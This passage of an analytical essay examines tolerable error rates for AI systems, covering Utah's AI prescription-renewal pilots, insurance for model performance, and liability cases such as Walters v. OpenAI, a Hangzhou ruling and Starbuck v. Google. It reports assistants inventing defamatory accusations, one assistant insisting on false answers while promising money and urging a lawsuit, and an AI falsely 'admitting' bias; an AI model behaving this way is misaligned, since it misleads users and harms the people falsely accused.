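The pilot's early results were less impressive. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget. A second doctor then reviewed these cases. At least one of the two doctors found renewal appropriate in 97% of all cases where the AI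 recommended it.

Doctronic would have missed Legion's 98% on either count. It would have missed Nolla's 95% on the first count and met it on the second. The second count favors the AI because a second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first one doubted, and sided with the AI in about two-thirds of them. Second doctors would probably have questioned some of the approved renewals too if they had reviewed them.

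The AI sent the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered this too cautious 31% of the time. Counting these as disagreements would lower the overall agreement to

0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69 = 0.85, or 85%

For safety, it is better to count the two kinds of disagreement separately, because an unnecessary referral takes up a doctor's time and delays the patient's medicine, while an inappropriate renewal can injure the patient.

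### What agreement with doctors can show

Agreement is an imperfect substitute for accuracy because doctors also disagree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that doctors agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two doctors agree on only about 91% of renewals, an AI that decides as well as either of them will usually fail a test that requires 98% agreement. It could pass if its cases were easier or if its reviewers tended to defer to its recommendations, though such deference would make the test less useful.

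The doctors also judged the renewals on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new medicine and the AI didn't find it elsewhere, the AI and the doctor could agree on a dangerous renewal. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone don't show that a tool is safe for independent use across real patient populations.

A fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives Legion's thresholds. In the first stage, doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of 250 requests, which permits at most four disagreements. If doctors would disagree with 3% of the AI's decisions in the long run, the AI would still have about a 13% chance of passing. The next stage permits at most nine disagreements in 1,000 requests. The stricter limit makes sense because a doctor can stop a bad renewal in the first stage, but in the second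 the prescription has already gone to the pharmacy when the doctor sees it.

Nolla's AI makes new prescriptions, which the state considers riskier than renewals. It may prescribe only treatments that patients apply to the skin, and hard stops are supposed to block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or has severe acne. These stops amount to a conventional safety system around the AI, like the one Braband and Schäbe suggest. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In its own description, the office requires two doctors to approve each one and asks for good results across "hundreds of cases".

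The rule that the AI may not miss a single hard stop sounds stricter than it is. Suppose that Nolla has 300 cases and one patient in twenty should trigger a hard stop. Only those 15 cases are demands on the safety system. If it works in all 15, the result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 18% per demand:

1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

Testing the hard stops on invented patients could provide hundreds more tests without endangering anyone. The state requires independent auditors to stress-test these safeguards, which should provide better evidence than waiting for real patients to trigger them, as when a pregnant patient asks for acne cream.

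The limits in these pilots determine how much supervision the AI needs. A company that misses a target can continue its pilot while it improves, but it stays at its current stage and doctors keep checking as before. A severe adverse event in Nolla's pilot would bring back full review by doctors.

Companies can propose their own targets, but the office and the state's licensing agency must approve them after hearing from clinical reviewers. The office says it is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would cause harm that is severe or hard to undo. It has not published a calculation that derives 95%, 98% or 99% from this principle.

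The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also compares the AI with ordinary care. It considers whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records in light of the information American clinicians normally have when they renew prescriptions. This is a version of the rule that a new system should be at least as safe as the one it replaces. That baseline is reasonable if busy doctors often renew prescriptions with little information, but the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) worries about patients who stay on outdated treatment for months or years because nobody reassesses them.

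In April 2026 the board recommended suspending Doctronic's pilot immediately and complained that the state had not consulted it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal, which answers the concern about the first phase but not about the later ones. After about three months, the office reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors as none, minor or minor-to-moderate. Because doctors approved every renewal during that time, the record cannot show how many injuries the AI would have caused on its own.

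### AI note-taking in health services

Software that writes clinical notes is far more common than AI that prescribes, but health services have been slower to give it a numeric limit. NHS England's 2025 guidance on such software relies on risk assessments by the supplier and the hospital, monitoring, and clinicians who check each note. The underlying NHS safety standards call for grids of likelihood and severity, much like the one Asgari and colleagues used. A hospital can decide that an error is too likely for its severity, but there is no national maximum for false statements per note.

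A maximum failure rate would first need to specify whether it applies to notes or sentences. Asgari and colleagues found 84 major false statements in 450 notes containing 12,999 sentences. If no note had more than one, 18.7% of the notes contained a major false statement, compared with 0.65% of the sentences. If 90% of outputs had to be free of major false statements, the software would fail when each note counted as an output but easily pass when each sentence did. Both measures leave out the 286 major omissions.

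Health services can manage without a numeric limit more easily for these notes than in Utah's later phases, because a clinician is supposed to read each note before signing it. This safeguard depends on how carefully clinicians read, and they may read less carefully as the notes improve.

### Insurance against bad performance

Utah requires companies in its prescribing pilots to carry insurance against harm from AI decisions or to show that they can cover it themselves. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for such harm in its terms of service. Because the company cannot simply pass the risk to its patients, it has a reason to find out how large it is.

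Some insurers cover poor model performance itself. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered such cover since 2018, and the Canadian company Armilla began offering a related product through insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. The insurer tests the model, agrees a performance level with the customer and pays for losses if the model later falls below that level. Armilla gave the example of a chatbot that gives correct information 95% of the time at first but only 85% later.

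In the simplest case, the insurer needs a premium of at least

premium = probability of falling below the agreed level × average payment

If the chatbot has a 2% chance of falling below the agreed performance level during the year, and the average payment would be $500,000, the premium has to be at least $10,000 before the insurer's costs and profit. A lower agreed level makes a payment less likely and the policy cheaper. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to measure the error rate well, and a customer can learn something about that rate from the price.

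But the agreed level is not a tolerable failure rate. If the assistant that answers a million dose questions a year is right exactly 95% of the time, it gives 50,000 wrong doses. Under the assumptions in the dose calculation, these cause 50 serious harms a year. The performance policy pays nothing, because the assistant has met the agreed level. Covering a patient's claim would require liability insurance.

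Liability insurers have begun to exclude such claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability. An operator could therefore be covered for a drop in its assistant's accuracy but not for an injury caused by a wrong answer. This is presumably why Utah asks for insurance that explicitly covers AI.

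Insurers have reason to be cautious even when the average error rate is low. They normally rely on customers' losses being mostly independent, as with house fires in different cities. If a thousand clinics use the same model and an update makes it wrong about one drug, the clinics may all make claims in the same month. Insuring users of different companies' models helps only partly, because the models share many errors.

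### What the limits count and who chose them

| Limit | What it counts | Who chose it | Result of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 90% | Sampled outputs without any of 31 risks | State standards bodies, with companies and universities | The service fails the assessment |
| EU's "appropriate" accuracy | Whatever metric the provider declares | The provider, subject to the law and future standards | The system breaches the Act once the duties apply |
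| Utah's 95%, 98% and 99% | Decisions that doctors agree with | The company and the state | Doctors keep checking as before |
| Performance insurance | Results on an agreed measure | The insurer and its customer | The insurer pays for covered losses |

No published calculation derives these numbers from a tolerable level of harm, which is how the limits for a chemical plant's shutdown system are set. They are also much looser than the limit of 1 in 1,000 in the dose example. China's standard permits one risky output in ten, and Utah permits about one disagreement in 20, 50 or 100.

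Legion's 99% shows how much depends on what a disagreement means. The dose calculation assumed that people act on only 1% of wrong answers without checking, but most patients take the medicine that a pharmacy gives them. Assume that they always do, that a wrong prescription does serious harm 10% of the time, and that the state tolerates one serious harm per million renewals. The tolerable rate of wrong prescriptions is then

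1 ÷ (1,000,000 × 1 × 0.1) = 1 in 100,000

Legion's limit permits nearly 1,000 times as many disagreements. The two limits are compatible if only about one disagreement in 1,000 is a wrong prescription of that kind and the rest are problems such as a missing laboratory result. This is conceivable for renewals in general, given Doctronic's mild risk ratings. But Legion can have at most nine disagreements in its second stage, far too few to show that only one in 1,000 is dangerous.

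## Liability for negligence: when reasonable care excuses a false answer

Most companies that offer assistants do not have to meet a numeric limit on false answers. If a false answer harms somebody, a court may have to decide whether the company was careful enough. In a negligence claim, the injured person generally has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would, and that this caused the harm. Liability depends on what the company did, so a known error rate does not by itself make the company liable.

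The American judge Learned Hand put the idea into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Courts seldom do the arithmetic, but it is easy to do for the dose assistant. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the assistant causes one serious harm a year. Suppose that a court values this harm at $1 million. The costs in the table are invented, and the pharmacists take five minutes per answer at $60 an hour.

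| Precaution | Cost per year | Harm prevented per year | Negligent to leave out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare every dose with a drug database | $200,000 | $900,000 | Yes |
| Have pharmacists check all million answers | $5 million | At most $1 million | No |

An operator whose assistant is wrong once in 1,000 answers would be negligent if it could have bought the database check and didn't. If paying for the pharmacists were the only precaution available, the same error rate would be excusable. The ALARP principle can be stricter. Under the factor of 10 that Britain's nuclear regulator starts from for high risks, the operator would have to pay for the pharmacists too.

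### Walters v. OpenAI

On 3 May 2023, Frederick Riehl, who edits a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had just filed against the attorney general of Washington State. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, the summary was accurate when Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint. When he then gave ChatGPT only a link, it replied that it had no access to the internet, but after repeated requests it produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money as the foundation's treasurer.

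Walters had never been the treasurer, and the lawsuit had nothing to do with him. Riehl knew this because he sat on the foundation's board and had the real complaint. He confirmed within about an hour and a half that the summary was false, and he never published it. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), Riehl and Walters later tried to reproduce the error, but there is no evidence that ChatGPT repeated it. The error therefore seems to have been a confabulation in the narrow sense, meaning an answer that is false and arbitrary.

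Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company in May 2025, without a trial, on three separate grounds:

1. The output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the link, OpenAI had warned him about errors, and he had seen "flat-out fictional" answers before.
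2. OpenAI was not at fault. Walters had not shown negligence, let alone the worse fault that American law requires when the plaintiff is a public figure.
3. Walters had no damages to recover. He admitted under oath that the output had not harmed him, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia requires before it allows punitive damages.

The second ground matters most for error rates. In Georgia, a publisher is negligent if it falls short of what a reasonable publisher in its position would do. OpenAI's brief quotes an earlier ruling that the profession largely sets this standard. Proof normally comes from expert testimony, and Walters offered none. OpenAI's expert, Jules White, reported that all the major language models hallucinate and that OpenAI had gone to great lengths to reduce the problem. He also thought that checking answers for accuracy in real time was not technically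 feasible, and that trying would reduce the speed that makes a language model useful.

Judge Cason concluded that OpenAI had taken reasonable care. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* quotes her two reasons: the company's "industry-leading efforts" to make hallucinations less likely and its "robust and recurrent warnings" about them. Neither reason required a figure for how often ChatGPT was wrong.

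Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent man would not "unleash a system on the public that makes up random false statements about others", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*. Cason answered that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. If that knowledge were enough, OpenAI could not offer a language model at all, however much care it took to reduce errors. Such a rule would be strict liability, which applies regardless of care.

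Her answer is convincing, because every brake maker also knows that some brakes will fail, but it addresses only the claim that OpenAI should not have released ChatGPT. Negligence cases more often concern a particular missing precaution. Here, one possible precaution was to decline requests to summarize a document from a link alone. Riehl's version of ChatGPT could not open links, so it could only guess at what such a document said. Software could have detected every such request without checking any facts. OpenAI might have had a good reply, for instance that this rule would also block harmless requests, but Walters gave the court no evidence about such a precaution.

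### When the leading company sets the standard

In his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, law professor Eric Goldman calls the lawsuit terrible but finds a weakness in the court's test. He points out that a company as dominant as OpenAI in effect sets its own industry standard and will probably always meet it, while smaller companies without its resources may not. He also expects expensive disputes about which companies belong to the industry and whether a defendant should have adopted a new technique that works better than the usual ones.

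In ordinary negligence cases, American courts can find a whole industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges that sank in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Tug owners did not generally use radios, but Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new devices. Goldman's criticism therefore applies best to defamation, where the profession's own habits count for more, at least in Georgia.

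Competition has also weakened OpenAI's claim to lead the industry. GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis's test was more than five times Gemini 4 Carbon's, so a plaintiff's expert could argue that a rival had shown how to make a model guess far less often. OpenAI's expert could reply that Astra ranked near the top for accuracy, and the court would have to decide which measure is better evidence of reasonable care.

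### The Hangzhou ruling

In 2025 a Chinese user asked an assistant about university admissions and got false information about a campus. When he tried to correct it, the assistant insisted that it was right. It also promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

The court ruled for the provider in December 2025, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), written by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, relies on the court's announcement because the judgment was not public in February 2026. The assistant's promise of money did not bind the provider, because an AI system is not a legal person in China, the assistant was not acting as the company's agent, and the user could not reasonably treat its words as the company's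 commitment.

The user also had to prove that the provider was at fault, because the court classed the assistant as a service, not a product. The court reasoned partly that generative AI lacks standardised, stable and inspectable quality metrics, and that strict liability would burden providers and hold back innovation.

The point about metrics is partly right, since error rates depend on what testers count and can change with every update. But a provider could still choose a unit, such as wrong doses per answer, and measure it for each version. If the industry agreed on such tests, the court's reason would be much weaker, and it would be easier to argue that an assistant is a product.

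The court held providers to a strict duty to review illegal and harmful content, but did not require them to guarantee that everything else is accurate. Chinese rules require providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, which is a duty of conduct. The court considered current technology unable to check every answer from an assistant that people can ask about anything. It expected a provider to tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, and to add conspicuous warnings when a professional question involves someone's safety or property. A provider must also use the industry's standard techniques, so that its service is as reliable as the market average.

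The provider in this case had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the interface. It had completed the required security filings and assessments, and showed evidence of several layers of safeguards. The filings are weak evidence of accuracy, because even the newer standard, GB/T 45654-2025, gives accuracy little weight.

Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG concludes that errors alone do not make a provider liable in China. She advises companies to keep records they can use in court, including incident logs and every version of their warnings.

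The outcome might well be different for a health service. The court expects more of providers in fields such as healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship, but apparently did not specify how much more. It also stressed that the user had suffered no actual harm. The dose assistant would clearly fall under the higher duty. It is less clear which duty applies when a patient asks a general-purpose assistant about a dose.

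### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI products produced 22 false statements about him between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They included claims that he had assaulted women, abused a minor and shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of them are true. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026).

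Her decision does not find that Google did anything wrong. On a motion to dismiss, a Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's allegations as true and asks only whether the claim could possibly succeed. Volokh and Bambauer (2026), in *Can AI Libel You?*, describe the state's rules on this point as unusually permissive. In *Walters*, Cason also denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss, in January 2024 and without a detailed explanation, as Reason's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reports, but OpenAI won the case 16 months later.

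Some of Starbuck's evidence shows how little a plaintiff needs to reach discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence. According to his complaint, Google's AI "admitted" that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against people its executives disagree with. Both statements look like confabulations, since a language model normally has no record of other people's conversations or of its developers' motives. Google made a similar objection, but Adams held that she could not assume in Google's favour that the AI was wrong, and left the question for discovery.

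The case also uses a different test from negligence. For this motion, both sides treat Starbuck as a public figure, so he must eventually prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Adams did not decide whether Google took reasonable care. She also did not decide whether an AI system's output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for its motion that it can.

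Starbuck, unlike Walters, had complained beforehand. In December 2023 he publicly alerted Google to false statements by Bard, an earlier assistant that Google later merged into Gemini. An employee corresponded with him for some weeks, then wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) suggests that Google could be liable for what Bard produced, but Adams treats those statements only as possible evidence of what Google knew. Two letters that Starbuck sent on 31 July and 12 August 2025 matter more, because they reached Google's legal department before any of the 22 statements appeared. Neither side has shown the letters to the court. Adams found it possible that they listed the same accusations, and that the people responsible read them and did nothing.

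Notice of this kind can also matter in a negligence case. A company may know that one answer in 1,000 is false without knowing which one. A letter that identifies a false statement makes further harm easier to foresee and prevent, so P rises and B falls in Hand's formula.

A warning makes a false answer much easier to prevent if the assistant gives that answer consistently. Starbuck's list includes four instances, within two weeks, of the claim that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Once Google knew about that claim, it could presumably have blocked it. The story about the shooting appears only once, and nobody could have warned Google about it in advance. Google might still have prevented it with a broader rule, such as barring its assistants from accusing Starbuck of a crime without a real source. Google complained that Starbuck had not explained how it could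 have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no binding case that required Starbuck to do so this early, but a court judging Google's conduct will probably want an answer.

No later ruling on Google's fault seems to have followed by early December 2026. Starbuck dropped a similar case against Meta.

### Cases with real losses

Walters and the Chinese user both lost partly because the false answers had caused them no losses. Some newer plaintiffs allege substantial losses. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over false claims that the state's attorney general had sued it. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that, according to the complaint, customers cancelled contracts after finding these claims through Google. In January 2026 a federal judge sent a Minnesota case of this kind back to state court because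 Google had moved it to federal court too late. The company in that case claimed more than $24 million, according to Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026). The ruling did not address whether Google was careful.

The pastor who is suing OpenAI over his pulmonary embolism alleges physical injury. He also accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* discusses *Winters v. OpenAI*, apparently the same case, which combines product liability with a claim of "negligence per se". Under that doctrine, breaking a law that protects people like the plaintiff can itself count as a lack of care. If the claim succeeds, OpenAI could not avoid liability for it by showing that its rivals do the same.

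Reasonable care is an especially important defence for American developers because they may not be covered by Section 230, a federal law that usually protects websites from liability for what their users post. Volokh and Bambauer argue that the law does not cover text generated by a company's own AI. According to UTS (2026), a court in Munich has held Google directly responsible for false AI summaries, though in a preliminary injunction and not in a negligence claim.

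### A standard that moves with the industry

The courts in Georgia and Hangzhou both compared the company with others in its industry, and neither named a permitted error rate. One advantage of this approach is that judges don't have to choose a number for a technology they don't know well. Another is that the standard tightens as the technology improves, which the Hangzhou court made explicit by describing the duty of care as dynamically adjustable. The version of ChatGPT that Riehl used had no access to the internet, but many assistants now search before they answer, so a company that offered the 2023 version today would find it much harder to show reasonable care.

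The "average market level" would be an odd standard if a court took it literally. Suppose that five assistants give wrong answers to 5%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 21% of the same questions. The average is 10%, and only the last assistant is worse. If its developer reduces its rate to 10%, the average falls to 7.8%. Three assistants are now worse than average, although two of them have not changed. The Hangzhou court avoided this problem by looking at the provider's safeguards instead of calculating an average.

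Comparing an assistant with the rest of the industry also can't establish whether its remaining harm is tolerable. Under the assumptions in the dose calculation, if every company's assistant gave a wrong dose in 5% of answers, each would meet the industry average but seriously harm 50 people per million questions. If the other assistants instead made one error per million answers, an assistant that made one per 100,000 would look careless, even though it would harm only one person in a century.

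Comparing an assistant with its competitors tells us least about reasonable care when they all make the same error. If several companies' assistants repeat the same outdated dose, each company can cite the others in its defense, although the dose is no safer for the patient.

### Would publishing a tolerable rate help the defendant?

Suppose the operator of the dose assistant publishes its limit of 1 in 1,000, the calculation behind it and its test results. If a patient sues, these documents are evidence of care, because they show that the operator considered the possible harm, decided how much checking was necessary and carried it out. They are more informative than an expert's opinion that a company leads its industry. Under Cason's reasoning, publishing them would not be an admission of negligence, because knowing that errors will occur is not enough to make an operator negligent.

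A low failure rate could also help an operator defend against a claim of actual malice. Cason considered whether anyone at OpenAI could have known that the output "would probably be false". If only one answer in 1,000 is wrong, any particular answer is very probably right. But an operator that knew its assistant usually failed on questions about private individuals, and let it answer them anyway, would have a weaker defence.

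The documents could hurt the operator in other ways. If tests showed an error rate of 1 in 200, above the operator's own limit, and the operator kept the assistant in use, the patient could cite that limit against it. American courts generally let juries treat a breach of a company's own rules as evidence of negligence, though not as conclusive proof. Publication would also make it easier to find a competitor with a lower rate and ask what it did differently. Some jurors may recoil from a company that wrote down how many injuries it would tolerate, even if the number is very low.

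Meeting the limit would not settle the matter either if the operator had refused to pay for the database check.

A published error limit should help a company that meets it and keeps looking for cheap improvements, but hurt one that adopts it for show. Companies still have little legal reason to publish a limit, because OpenAI and the Chinese provider both won their cases without one. A company that never measures its error rate also creates less evidence against itself. Courts could change this by treating the failure to measure as carelessness, at least in health, where the Hangzhou court already expects more of providers.

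### What warnings can do

In *Walters*, OpenAI's warnings made it less reasonable for Riehl to take the output as fact, and they also counted as part of the company's care. OpenAI argued that they ruled out reckless disregard for the truth as well. One warning, directly below the box where Riehl typed his questions, was that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

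AEI, an American think tank, welcomes the result because it gives developers a reason to be open about their products' faults. But a general statement that errors are possible takes almost no effort to write and reveals very little about those faults. Goldman observes that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, there is no point in bringing cases like this one.

Companies would take a risk by relying on Cason's reasoning, which concerned a reader who had already caught ChatGPT inventing things and who had the real document. A patient with neither advantage might reasonably believe a confident answer about a dose. In *Starbuck*, Adams declined to consider Google's disclaimers at that stage because she did not know what they stated, how prominent they were or who had seen them. She also noted that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of deliberate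 falsehood.

Warnings may lose legal weight as assistants improve. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects that as users come to trust assistants more, they will more often treat answers as authoritative despite any disclaimer. That would make it harder to argue that a reasonable user does not take an answer as fact. She thinks a claim like Walters's would probably fail in England for a different reason. English law requires serious harm to the claimant's reputation, which is difficult to show when the only reader did not believe the statement.

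A warning prevents harm only if it changes what people do. A general notice like the one that made no difference to the medical students in Blanchard and colleagues' review might reduce a company's liability without preventing injuries. The Hangzhou court's demand for conspicuous warnings on questions about safety is more promising, because such a warning appears when the user most needs to check. An operator could test its wording by measuring how many wrong answers users act on with and without it. The results would also provide a better figure for reliance in the dose calculation.

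Warnings protect people less when the assistant's false statements are about them. Wolf River's customers could have read a disclaimer and still chosen another solar company to be safe. The company had no chance to heed a warning, and could protect itself only by finding the false statement and asking Google to correct it.

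## Strict liability and injunctions: whether the state of the art excuses a false answer

Under some laws, reasonable care is not a defence. In the European Union, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defective product even if it was careful. Courts in some countries can also order a company to stop repeating a false statement, whether or not the company was careless.

### The EU's new product liability rules

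The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, even if people use it over the internet, as they do with most assistants. The recitals, which explain the directive's articles, explicitly mention AI systems and treat their developers as manufacturers.

The old rules still cover earlier products, so an assistant released in November 2026 starts under them. A substantially modified product counts as a new one, even if the change is a software update. Developers also release new models every few months, so the new rules should soon cover most assistants in use.

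Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that by August, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, twelve countries had drafts, and seven had taken first steps. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Some countries will probably be late. A patient in one of them could not normally sue a company under the directive itself, because directives bind governments, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

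Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of data not used for work. Purely financial losses and privacy violations do not count on their own.

| False answer | Consequence | Does the damage qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong dose | A patient is poisoned | Yes |
| An invented software package | Malicious code deletes a programmer's private photos | Yes |
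| An invented court case | A lawyer has to pay a penalty | No |
| An invented lawsuit | A solar company loses customers | No |
| An invented fraud conviction | A teacher does not get a job | No |

The patient and the programmer would still have to prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

### What makes an assistant defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or "that a person is entitled to expect". Judges consider what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what the injured person expected. They also consider how the manufacturer presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it and what its intended users need. An assistant for patients would presumably have to be safer than one for pharmacists, who can recognise an absurd dose.

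Warnings carry less weight than they did in *Walters*. According to the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The manufacturer also cannot exclude liability in its terms of service. However, a court may reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, for instance by ignoring a clear instruction to ask a pharmacist.

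If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, judges also consider whether it failed to do so. The recitals give a smoke alarm as an example, and the program that checks doses against a drug database could be another. Its failures could count against its manufacturer even if it stops nine wrong doses in ten.

The directive makes defects easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which may include documents it has to compile. A company that keeps logs but has never calculated an error rate might therefore have to produce the data needed to calculate one. If it fails to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product is defective. The court also presumes this if a defect is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove, and the recitals mention machine learning as an example. The company can try to rebut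 either presumption.

### A defence for defects nobody could discover

Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This is a narrow form of the state-of-the-art defence, because it does not excuse a defect that could be discovered but not yet prevented.

The EU's highest court explained the test in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), a case about the same defence in the 1985 rules. British law made the defence depend on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission argued that this wording turned strict liability into negligence. The court dismissed the Commission's case because British judges could still apply the law correctly. But it held manufacturers to the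 most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of the industry's usual practice or what the manufacturer actually knew.

Knowledge counts as part of the state of the art only if it is accessible. The court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, contrasted research published in English by an American university with a study in a local Chinese-language journal, which a European manufacturer might have had no realistic chance of finding. Research on confabulation is easy to find, and much of it is free to read online.

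OpenAI's evidence in *Walters* would have had a different value under the EU's defence. The fact that all major language models hallucinate would show that the problem was known. Whether OpenAI could feasibly check every answer would be irrelevant, because the defence does not depend on whether the company could have prevented the error.

The new directive also extends the defence's time frame. The old rules counted only what was known when the product first went on sale, but courts now also consider what becomes known while the manufacturer controls the product, including any time when it can still supply updates. A company controls an assistant on its own servers for as long as people use it, so what researchers learn after launch probably counts too.

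Member states can keep existing exceptions to the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to disallow the defence, that Hungary limits it for medicines, and that Germany excludes it for genetically engineered products. A country may also introduce a new exception for a specific category of products if the exception is proportionate and serves the public interest. A government could do this for health assistants, but it might make little difference if the defence already fails for known errors.

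### Does a published error rate defeat the defence?

Suppose the operator of the dose assistant publishes an error rate of 1 in 1,000, and a wrong dose injures a patient. The patient's lawyer could argue that the operator cannot call the defect undiscoverable, because the operator had measured how often it occurs. The operator could answer that it knew some doses would be wrong but not which ones.

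Courts have rejected the state-of-the-art defence for other products whose risks were known. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients in England had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when doctors knew about the risk but had no test to find the infected blood. The High Court held that the defence does not cover a known risk, even if nobody can tell which bags are infected. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a similar result in 1995 for a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a tiny crack. A wrong dose given by a language assistant is often easier to discover than infected blood was, because anyone can ask the question and compare the answer with the medicine's leaflet.

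Publishing the rate does little to weaken the operator's legal position, because courts would hold the operator to the accessible research on confabulation even if it had never tested its assistant. The state-of-the-art defence is more useful when the science was incomplete. If an assistant correctly reports that no interaction between two drugs is known, and researchers discover a dangerous one a year later, its developer could rely on the defence for answers given before the discovery.

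The operator's better argument is that an expected error is not a defect. In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), patients sued over metal hip implants that shed debris and sometimes had to be replaced early. The English judge noted that every artificial hip eventually wears out, and asked whether this model carried a materially higher risk of early failure than comparable implants. She found that the patients had not proved that it did. In effect, she used a failure rate to decide whether the product was defective.

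The two English cases suggest different definitions of a defect for the dose assistant. The table assumes that the public is entitled to expect at most one wrong dose in 1,000.

| What counts as a defect | Assistant wrong once in 2,000 answers | Assistant wrong once in 200 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Any dangerously wrong dose | Defective | Defective |
| More than one wrong dose in 1,000 | Not defective | Defective |

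A tolerable failure rate matters only under the second definition, where the court would decide what the public is entitled to expect. The operator's own limit on failures would be evidence, but it could not lower what the public is entitled to expect any more than a warning could.

The second definition makes it harder to establish what caused the injury. If the assistant is wrong once in 200 answers and the limit is one in 1,000, the share of its errors above the limit is

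1 − (0.001 ÷ 0.005) = 0.8, or 80%

Nobody can tell whether the error affecting a particular patient was one of these excess errors or one that the limit would have allowed. Under the directive, courts presume a causal link when the damage is typical of the defect, which helps the patient. But at an error rate of one in 800, only 20% of the errors are excess, so the operator might try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the patient would probably have received the wrong dose anyway.

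Neither English case binds courts in the EU, and both apply the older rules. A dedicated dose assistant seems closer to the blood case, because patients use it to get a safe dose and cannot tell which answers are wrong. The argument from *Gee* is stronger for a general-purpose assistant that nobody presents as a source of medical advice.

### Defective software or mere information?

A false answer may fall outside the directive. On 31 December 2016, an Austrian newspaper recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and mistakenly advised readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction.

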